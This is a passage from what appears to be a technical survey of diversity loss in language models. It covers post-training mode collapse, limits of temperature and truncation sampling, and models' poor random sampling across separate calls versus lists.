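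If the rewards are exactly equal, the second term in the comparison disappears and the two answers keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. The four jokes would stay at 40/30/20/10. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' typicality account, in which the same four probabilities sharpen because the more typical of two equally good jokes earns a higher reward. This typicality bias is one possible source of the reward gaps that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse.

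The accounts still predict that different answers will dominate. A typicality bias favours whatever the base model already preferred, whereas reward gaps in general can favour a rare answer. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the more probable answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the less probable one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. Training makes the two equally likely when the penalty weight β is 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. With a stronger penalty the first answer stays more likely, and with a weaker one the second becomes more likely. Removing the bias from the comparisons would restore the variety of jokes, according to Zhang and colleagues' theory, but it would not help with a genuine 55/45 preference, which calls for a different training objective.

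Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Under the formula, the optimum then keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among correct answers. If the starting model makes one correct answer fifteen times as likely as another, the optimum does the same, so training toward it can't recover a more even spread. GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards as a case in which the objective itself tends to specify collapse, but that is too strong as a general statement, because the optimum would also preserve an even spread if the starting model had one.

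Actual training can narrow the distribution further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer "1" or "2", with the same reward for either. With the ordinary objective, all runs except one ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model had preferred. To see how this can happen, suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest form of this training, each answer has one adjustable score, which rises in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The first answer's score rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second's by only 0.04, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second, although both are correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level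 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only opposes.

When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers the same probability, the model learned a nearly even mix in many runs. This is better evidence of a cause than the HelpSteer regression because they changed the objective and saw the diversity change, although their task is far simpler than writing a joke.

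### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

The formulas concern preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but assistants usually go through supervised fine-tuning first. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout post-training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries, maths and code to stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they sampled 16 independent answers at a temperature of 0.6.

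All the checkpoints descend from one base model, along three lines. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line had the same types of stage, but its fine-tuning examples came from more sources and contained no reasoning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured by the mean pairwise distance between embeddings and averaged over the tasks.

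| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity before any training on preference comparisons. A typicality bias in its own preference data therefore cannot explain that loss, though the two teacher models had also been post-trained and may have passed on the effects. The loss was largest on questions that call for a range of views. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think's diversity fell by 78%.

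The Instruct line's 38% loss of diversity is measured against the base model, but its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. That checkpoint had only 38% of the base diversity left, and the Instruct fine-tuning raised this to 62%, so further training can bring back some variety. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader mix of sources, and they conclude more generally that the composition of the training data determines the collapse. The comparison shows only that data and diversity vary together, because the new data also differed in other ways, such as the lack of written reasoning. The Instruct line also had more diversity for DPO to remove than the Think line did, which helps explain DPO's unequal effect.

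The RL-Zero models kept their diversity partly because training had changed them less than it changed Instruct and Think, which makes their 93% less attractive. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their single attempts were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories did no better than the base model's in comparisons by a language-model judge. The Think and Instruct stories won more than 97% of such comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

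Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 changed diversity little on average, even though it used no KL penalty and a simple reading of the formula for G would therefore predict extreme concentration on the highest-scoring answers. Equal rewards for correct answers and limited training may explain this. There were exceptions, such as GSM8K, where reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base diversity in the Instruct line.

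### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Part of the loss in diversity is desirable, because a model also becomes less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from a real narrowing by comparing the diversity of all answers with that of correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. Suppose the diversity of all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and that of correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Half of the total drop of 0.20 is then a real narrowing among correct answers, and the other half comes from the disappearance of errors.

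The real share was 83% on IFEval and 57% to 64% on the maths tasks. It was lower on the programming tests, at 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The low HumanEval value depends on the measure, since Think's correct programs were still more alike in structure than the base model's. On GSM8K, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, with a Vendi score of 1.7, while Think and Instruct gave about 15, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. The Vendi score can rise with the number of answers, so this comparison, if anything, understates the narrowing.

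This division isn't possible for stories or opinions, where no program can mark an answer as wrong. Some of the variety that the base model loses there also has little value, such as text that wanders off topic.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the uniformity. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's response so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but the diversity of the final answers barely changed. It rose by 0.025 on IFEval, where the gap to the base model was 0.153, and by 0.046 on stories. This suggests that the uniformity comes from the trained weights rather than from writing out reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that training had not prepared the model to answer this way. They also conclude more broadly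 that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but this goes further than their test supports, because they tried only one such change and did not test joint generation.

### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give high probability to the answers in its training data. If those answers cover few ideas, a model that imitates them closely will too. With only one target answer per prompt, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, even if a hundred others would have been acceptable. A model cannot rely on memorised answers for new prompts, so the variety of its answers there depends on the range of ideas it learns from the data as a whole.

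Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the pattern that this explanation predicts. They asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 for stories that begin with "Once upon a time". A language model labelled features such as the place, the genre and the main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller instruction-tuned ones. In separate fine-tuning runs, diversity was lower when the model fit the training data more closely, and adding more examples reduced it further. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which would account for the reversal. Asking for several stories in one context raised the entropy of the instruction-tuned models, but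 not to the level of the base models.

Fine-tuning on one-sided data can quickly make a model's answers one-sided. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned three models towards one side. Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out test questions, and the shift extended to topics absent from training. DPO and RLHF produced similar shifts. This training is more extreme than ordinary post-training, which mixes many aims, but it isolates the effect of a one-sided signal.

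The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, and in DPO and RLHF the decline was larger with a weaker KL penalty. This matters for joint generation because a varied list depends on a model's ability to produce alternatives on request. Dierking and colleagues then gave the models further training in which they only had to recognise which answer matched a described view. This restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the one-sided default.

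### The same answers from different models

Different models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, which limits the variety a user can get by asking several of them. Jiang and colleagues measured this similarity with 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations, studying more than 70 models and reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" in their descriptions of a phone case. Jiang and colleagues call the similarity within and between models the Artificial Hivemind.

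How striking these numbers are depends on what they are compared with. Answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers from 43 of the original models that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range between models, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

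Jiang and colleagues also counted how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to a prompt, out of 1,250 answers from 25 models. The average was about eight. It would be one if the models' answers were completely separate. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random, so the models' answers are some way from fully mixed.

The best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors directly and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers from the 43 original models. In answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5% and the weaver in 13.6%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither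 team has human answers for comparison. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it very often too, and some of the concentration would then match human writing.

Jiang and colleagues leave open what causes the similarity between models. A typicality bias would produce it if base models trained on overlapping web text assign the highest probability to the same answers. Random errors in separate reward models would tend to make the models differ. Models also learn from one another's outputs. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's Instruct line included text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and according to *Generative AI mode collapse*, even models without RLHF have acquired ChatGPT's tendencies through such data.

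## Why a higher temperature does not bring back the missing answers

After post-training, many acceptable answers keep some probability, but too little to appear in a few calls. Developers can respond by raising the temperature, which moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. Since the rest includes tokens that would ruin the answer, developers often add a truncation rule, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sets its threshold relative to the top token, so a setting of 0.05 drops every token less than a twentieth as probable as the top one.

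### What temperature leaves unchanged

If we could apply temperature to whole answers, it would divide the log-odds of any two answers a and b by T:

ln(q_T(a)/q_T(b)) = (1/T) × ln(q(a)/q(b))

In theory, a higher temperature could exactly undo the sharpening from a typicality bias. If post-training raised the base model's probabilities for four equally good jokes to the power 6, a temperature of 6 would restore the original 40/30/20/10 split. A model that answers 95/5 where a population splits 70/30 would match the population at a temperature of about 3.5.

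However, changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely. Skobelev and colleagues point out that no temperature can therefore match a target that ranks the answers differently. A model that answers 30/70 where the population splits 70/30 gets no closer than 50/50, however high the temperature. With more than two answers, a single temperature has to correct all the ratios between them, so the output can have the right amount of variety but the wrong distribution. For example, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that at a temperature of about 1.9, an OLMo model's text matched the entropy of its training data but not the distribution.

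In practice, the software applies temperature to one token at a time, so raising it can even reduce the variety of answers. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of a model that either stops at once, with probability 0.4, or continues to one of 100 equally likely endings. Two answers are the same with probability 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.01 ≈ 0.16. A higher temperature pushes the first choice towards 50/50 but leaves the endings equally likely, so the probability of a match rises towards 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.01 ≈ 0.25.

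### Rare answers and the invalid tail

Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why raising the temperature fails using two properties of the next-token distribution. They call a token valid if it can lead to at least one acceptable answer. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable answers that begin with it. For a random US state, "New" should be four times as probable as "Texas", because four states begin with "New". Shape calibration is stricter because it gives invalid tokens zero probability.

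In a made-up example, a question has ten acceptable answers, each one token long. The common answer has a probability of 90%, the nine rare ones have 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1%. The table shows the effect of raising the temperature. Its last column is the effective number of acceptable answers, which would be 10 if all ten were equally likely.

| Temperature | Common answer | Nine rare answers | Invalid tokens | Effective acceptable answers |
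|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 5.8 |

At T = 1, each rare answer is 10,000 times as probable as each invalid token. At T = 2 it is only 100 times as probable, and there are over 1,000 times as many invalid tokens as rare answers. The rare answers' combined share peaks at about 19% near T = 1.4, where almost 30% of draws are invalid. An even spread over the valid answers would give the rare ones 90%.

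Truncation could fix this example, because the valid tokens all rank first. With k = 10, top-k removes every invalid token, and a high temperature then spreads the probability almost evenly over the ten answers. But it is hard to know where to cut. If we apply common settings before raising the temperature, min-p at 0.05 keeps only the common answer, top-p at 0.95 also keeps five of the nine rare ones, and top-k at 50 lets in 40 invalid tokens. The right cutoff also changes from one token to the next. And if some rare answers ranked below a thousand invalid tokens, no cutoff could keep those answers without keeping the invalid tokens too.

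### How small losses multiply

Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a cutoff by its precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and its recall (the share of acceptable answers that remain reachable). Both values multiply across the steps of an answer. If every step keeps 90% of the acceptable answers still reachable, 50 steps keep 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Their compounding theorem concerns hard steps, at which high precision always costs some recall. Formally, every cutoff with −ln(precision) ≤ η at such a step has −ln(recall) ≥ ρ. Suppose an answer has at least m hard steps, and a truncation rule produces an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

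recall over whole answers ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ))/η))

whenever the bracket after ρ is positive. The proof treats ln(1/(1 − δ)) as a budget for lost precision. A hard step that loses more than η uses up a large part of the budget, so only a few steps can be lenient, and each of the others costs at least ρ in recall.

For example, suppose that reaching 95% precision at a hard step always excludes at least 10% of the acceptable answers, and that 90% of complete answers must be acceptable. Then at most two steps can fall below 95% precision. With ten hard steps, at most 43% of the acceptable answers remain reachable, and with fifty, at most 0.6%.

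The theorem assumes that the software draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps, as it would if an extremely high temperature were applied after a cutoff. Ordinary samplers keep the model's own probabilities, so a long tail of invalid tokens may do little harm. Plain sampling at T = 1 discards nothing, so every acceptable answer with nonzero probability stays reachable, though some might take millions of calls to appear. The theorem therefore shows only that no truncation rule can spread its draws evenly over the acceptable answers and stay accurate if there are many hard steps. It doesn't show that every truncation rule loses most of those answers.

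A second theorem covers unequal probabilities, and it applies even when all valid tokens rank first. It assumes that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Consider a step with two valid tokens. For 99% of draws to be valid, each token can be at most a tenth as probable as the one above it, so the two valid tokens split about 91/9 or more unevenly. That split is worth 1.36 equally likely choices instead of 2. Ten such steps leave at most 21 effective answers out of 1,024, a diversity of 2%. In general, if validity is at least 1 − ε and m steps offer a choice,

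diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. Under very strict validity, each choice then at least halves the bound. The constant factor is a simplification. In the models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined, probabilities fell steeply over the first ranks and more slowly after that.

### Tests on 14 models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested where valid tokens rank by forcing a model to continue with a chosen token, letting it finish by greedy decoding, and having a language model judge the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to continue a story that began with "In". The token ranked 201st, "Obsidian", led to a good story about Obsidian City. The 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded", but the 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and gave a good result. The 508th was a Chinese word in an English sentence, while "Eco-Station", at rank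 10,002, again led to a good story.

They repeated the procedure over three successive tokens at ten random positions in answers to NoveltyBench prompts. Even with the best possible cutoffs, higher recall meant lower precision, and this trade-off worsened from the first token to the third. This fits the compounding theorem, although three tokens are few compared with a whole story.

The judge is a weak point because it disagreed with human labels on 19% of 100 test answers. Errors scattered across the ranks would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that needs no judge. It ranks the tokens of human-written books, news and Wikipedia articles under five open models. Top-k at 10 would have excluded 18% of these tokens, and top-k at 50 or top-p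 at 0.9 would have excluded about 8%. At the 8% rate, if exclusions were independent, only 1.5% of 50-token human passages would contain no excluded tokens. So acceptable tokens often rank low, but this does not establish that unacceptable ones rank above them.

Tasks with a fully known set of valid answers avoid both problems. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct name a random US state, and compared ordinary truncation with an oracle cutoff. If n tokens are valid at a given step, the oracle keeps the n most probable tokens, whether or not they are the valid ones. It reached full validity and full diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short at every combination of temperature and setting tried, because they kept too many or too few tokens. For random digits, the oracle often came close to the ideal, but not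 when the digits' sum had an upper limit. That failure is the clearest evidence that the model can rank invalid tokens above valid ones, because a program can check validity exactly.

A different oracle measured the diversity lost on open-ended prompts. In the first two steps, it drew only from tokens judged valid, and then it let the model continue normally. The table compares it with the most diverse result from each ordinary method, across all tested temperatures and settings that kept validity at 0.8 or more.

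| Method | Mean pairwise distance (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for two steps | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature alone | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Top-k recovered about half of the oracle's gain in distance, so a well-tuned rule helps. The distances varied by 0.11 to 0.15 around these averages, which is more than the 0.07 gap between the oracle and top-k.

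Across nine sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, the overall trade-off between precision and recall improved only slightly with size. But at a precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size. Each figure averages only three positions, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from size.

### Hotter sampling in practice

Truncation is better at preventing broken text than at adding variety. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models without reasoning at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, mainly because their text ran to the length limit or never gave an answer. La Rosa ran four of these six with truncation at 1.3, and the best truncation rule for each brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation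 brought no improvement where a model had kept its accuracy at 0.7 and 1.0, and La Rosa did not measure diversity.

Researchers disagree about whether min-p improves on older sampling rules. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reported that it gave more accurate and more varied maths answers than top-p, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) examined a newer human evaluation and found no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Min-p scored higher mainly at settings where every method scored below its own best.

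A higher temperature can add only shallow variety to stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.2 wrote less varied stories than a version trained for variety did at 0.8. Raising the trained version's temperature slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone, but hardly changed the range of genres.

Raising the temperature can still help when one correct answer is enough. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and estimated the share it would solve at least once in 100 separate attempts. That share was 85% at a temperature of 0.8 and peaked at 91% at 2.6, before falling steeply near 3. The average structural difference between its correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

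Users cannot raise the temperature of a model that fixes it. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects changes to both temperature and top-p.

### Changing the context instead

The compounding theorem covers rules that keep the top-ranked tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban count top-k, top-p, min-p and seven other truncation rules among them in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026). Locally typical sampling is an exception because it keeps tokens whose surprise is close to the average, which sometimes excludes the most probable token. But a rule outside the theorem doesn't necessarily produce more variety. When Garcés Arias and colleagues compared locally typical sampling with top-p at the same retained probability, both excluded 8.8% of human tokens.

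The theorem also takes the model's next-token distributions as given. A different context changes these distributions and can change how the tokens rank. Once "California" is the first item of a list, the model can rank "Texas" first for the second item without a higher temperature. When Fithian and colleagues put Qwen3-4B's earlier programs into the prompt and asked for a different one, the structural difference reached 0.40, more than twice the difference at the temperature that gave the best coverage. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the context by varying the language in which a model reasons. At a temperature of 1, a mix of languages gave about as much diversity as English alone at a temperature of 2. Zhang and colleagues raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 with verbalized sampling, which changes only the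 prompt.

A list is a long answer that the model samples token by token, so the same limits apply to the list as a whole. Raising the temperature is no better at making two users' lists differ than at making their single answers differ.

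## Random draws from a known distribution: single calls and lists

Tasks such as rolling a fair die or naming a random digit have a known correct distribution, unlike a request for a joke. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how earlier answers in the context change a model's output, without needing a judge of quality or meaning.

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked models for a random digit either in 30 separate calls or 30 times in one conversation. The question was the same, so any difference came from the earlier answers. GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate calls, but gave each digit about 10% of the time over a conversation. On questions that asked for a random choice among several options, the share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer fell from 77% to 29%, and the share fell for all eight models tested. On questions that asked for a preference,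 GPT-4o's share fell less, from 89% to 68%.

The first turn of such a conversation has the same context as a separate call, so GPT-4o should still open with 7 about 70% of the time, and only later turns can even out the totals. Totals can be balanced even when single draws are not. Suppose a model asked for two coin flips gives heads first in 90% of its lists and always makes the second flip the opposite of the first. Every list is then half heads, but the first flip is heavily biased and the second is fully predictable from the first.

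### A thousand numbers in one response or in a thousand calls

Three Harvard researchers made a much larger comparison in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, once as a single list and once in 1,000 separate calls. Every prompt stated the distribution and its parameters. A set of numbers passed if a statistical test found no significant deviation from the stated distribution at the 1% level, so a perfect random sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

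When the models generated lists, the median model passed one of 15 tests (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed six (40%). When each draw came from a separate call, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed one. Changing the temperature barely helped. With separate calls at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 together passed one of 120 tests.

Because the tests assume independent draws, the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move) is a better guide to the quality of lists. The table gives the median over the 11 models. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

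| Distribution | List | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with a 70% chance of 1 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Poisson (counts with mean 5) | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Gamma (mean 4) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Cauchy | 5.9 | 3.2 |

For the uniform distribution, the researchers summarise the errors as about 0.01 for lists and 0.15 for separate calls. However, these are close to the best results for each method. The models' errors ranged from 0.009 to 0.19 for lists and from 0.15 to 0.51 for separate calls. For comparison, a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.01 with 1,000 draws, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. On the coin, seven models had an error of about 0.3 in separate calls, roughly the same as always giving the more likely side.

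The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is an exception. Separate calls came closer to it than lists did for ten of the 11 models. This is only weak evidence for separate calls, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean and the theoretical Wasserstein distance from it is infinite. The calculated distances depend heavily on a few extreme numbers in the random sample used for comparison. GPT-4o's separate calls had a smaller distance than its list (2.8 versus 3.3), but they failed the statistical test and the list passed.

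Lists can also match a distribution without matching the relationships within it. When the researchers asked three models for pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5, the second numbers in all three lists passed the test. But among pairs whose first number was positive, the second numbers failed for every model.

### Correction and drift in long lists

The quality of a list depends on its length. The Harvard researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 produce between 50 and 2,000 draws from a Gaussian distribution (the normal bell curve) and from the 70/30 coin. With lists, the error at first tended to fall, then rose steadily beyond 1,000 numbers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* describes this with two terms, a gain from correction and a loss from drift. Write E(N) for the expected error with N draws, N₀ for the shortest length tested, and E_min(N) for the lowest error at any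 tested length up to N:

Correction(N) = E(N₀) − E_min(N)

Drift(N) = E(N) − E_min(N)

E(N) = E(N₀) − Correction(N) + Drift(N)

Suppose the error is 0.10 at 50 numbers, 0.04 at 500 and 0.07 at 2,000. At 2,000, correction is 0.06 and drift is 0.03, so the last line gives 0.10 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.07. Because the lowest error cancels out, the equation holds for any series of numbers, so it describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it.

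Even a perfect random sampler would show correction in this sense, because chance errors shrink as draws accumulate. For the uniform distribution, the sampler's expected error falls from about 0.044 at 50 draws to 0.010 at 1,000, a "correction" of 0.034, although no draw depends on any other. Showing that a model adjusts to its earlier answers requires examining the order of the draws.

### Why more separate calls cannot raise the average error

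The same researchers report that the error also rose gradually with the number of separate calls. This conflicts with their formula for separate calls, in which the error settles at a fixed minimum equal to the distance between the model's distribution and the target.

If the calls are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the expected error cannot rise. Take N + 1 draws and leave out each one in turn, which gives N + 1 smaller sets of N draws. The frequencies in the full set are the average of the frequencies in the smaller sets. Wasserstein distance is convex, which means that the distance from an average to the target is at most the average of the separate distances. The full set is therefore no further from the target than the smaller sets are on average. Each smaller set has an expected error of E(N), so

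E(N + 1) ≤ E(N)

The reported rise must have another cause. The error in a single run can drift upwards by chance, or the calls may have come from different distributions, for instance if the provider changed the model or its settings during the experiment.

If the bias is constant, the p-values in the same experiment tend to fall as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes the same deviation easier to detect. The researchers interpret both trends as a mismatch that more draws expose, but this explains only the trend in the p-values.

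### Avoiding recent values

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a team at Google DeepMind studied the order of the draws. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits from 0 to 9 in separate calls, in a single list of 1,024, and iteratively, with either all the earlier draws or only the last one in the prompt.

The totals were close to even when the model saw the full history, but strongly biased when it saw only the last draw. In that case it mostly jumped between 7 and the digits 1 and 2. To produce even totals, the model therefore seems to need a history long enough to show which digits have come up too rarely.

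The researchers then measured autocorrelation, the correlation between draws a fixed number of places apart (the lag). For independent draws, it is close to 0 at every lag. With the full history, it was slightly negative at lags from 1 to about 10. Counts of successive pairs also showed that the model tended to move away from the digit it had just drawn.

One history printed in the paper shows the pattern clearly. Its first ten digits are all different, and so are the next ten, although ten independent digits are all different only 0.036% of the time. No digit follows itself in the first 60 draws, whereas independent draws would produce about six such repeats. When the model received these 60 digits and had to add another, the summary of its reasoning described the digits as irrelevant. The summary gave 1 as the next digit, but the model answered 4, so the written reasoning is a poor guide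 to how the history affects the draw.

Avoiding recent values can make totals more accurate than random sampling would. In a long series, the variance of the average equals the variance for independent draws multiplied by

1 + 2 × (sum of the autocorrelations over all lags)

If the autocorrelation were −0.03 at each of the first ten lags and 0 after that, the factor would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The variance of the average from series to series would be 40% of what it would be for independent draws, because the draws are negatively correlated.

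Some of Gemini's lists took this much further and repeated the ten digits in one fixed order, such as 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0. Each digit makes up almost exactly a tenth of such a list, so the list's total variation distance from the target is close to 0, but every number after the first cycle is predictable. The model also failed to track the length of its output, and some lists ran to more than 10,000 numbers.

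Neither lists nor the full history produced a good Gaussian distribution. A model can give ten digits equal shares by cycling through them, but a Gaussian requires unequal shares over a continuous range, which is probably much harder to keep track of.

### The first item of a list

The first item of a list has no earlier answers to balance against, which can explain why the first numbers of the DeepMind team's lists were unevenly distributed. The second digits were biased too, and the Gaussian lists always began within a narrow range. The wording of the list prompt was therefore not enough to produce fair draws, which suggests that the totals were better because later items depended on earlier ones.

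A good list thus does not help someone who takes its first item as a random choice. Using an outside random number to pick a position in a long list would work if the list's overall frequencies were right, since every item would be equally likely to be picked. Shuffling the list with an outside generator would remove patterns in the order, but the items would still not be independent, because the totals would be more regular than chance would typically produce.

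Many uses need one random decision per call, and bias in those decisions can be harmful. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* gives the example of a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, while an attacker who has watched its choices targets the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds whenever the agent inspects a different server, so even inspection would limit the success rate to 75%. Based on the choices three Gemini models made over 1,024 separate calls, the attack would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two, despite a prompt to choose each server with equal probability.

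The problem also affects ordinary text. In one test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, models described people in coats and were instructed to choose evenly among seven colours. In separate calls, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

### Bringing randomness into separate calls

Separate calls fail at these tasks because they draw from a skewed distribution, and post-training appears to be partly responsible for the skew. When asked for a random digit with thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B put 66% of the probability on a single digit, while its base model put no more than 14% on any digit. The DeepMind team found a similar contrast in Olmo 3, with 69% after post-training and 14% in the base model.

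A model can do much better if each call includes a random number from outside. The DeepMind team supplied a number between 0 and 1 and asked models to convert it into a draw from the target distribution. For seven colours and the number 0.639, the model calculates 7 × 0.639 ≈ 4.5, rounds down to 4 and picks the fifth colour (counting from 0). Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed it for a Gaussian distribution. All the randomness came from the supplied number, so the models only had to carry out a fixed calculation. When they had to choose their own seed, the starting number for a random-number algorithm, they chose some seeds more often than others and the draws were biased again.

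Letting a model run code doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Gemini models wrote Python programs that called a standard random function, but their draws were still heavily biased, possibly because the software environment started every run from the same seed. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time helped, though only Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably.

In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), the model receives a flip of another coin and is asked to accept or reject it according to the desired odds. Models asked for a flip directly were considerably more biased, even though they could describe a fair coin correctly.

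Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, use no external source of randomness. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. Models often add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by the number of options and use the remainder. Adding more characters makes the choice less biased. Suppose there are two options and each code is odd with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The 0.6 probability of an odd result with one character becomes 0.48 with two and 0.504 with three, which is closer to an even split each time.

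The method brought DeepSeek-R1 close to a real random-number generator. For a coin with a 30/70 split, Misaki and Akiba measured the error over sets of 100 calls by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The method reduced the error from 0.070 to 0.0015, compared with 0.0019 for the generator. In further tests with the same model, it also did better than iterative sampling with the full history. Separate calls can therefore match a known distribution better than joint generation if each call first creates some variation of its own.

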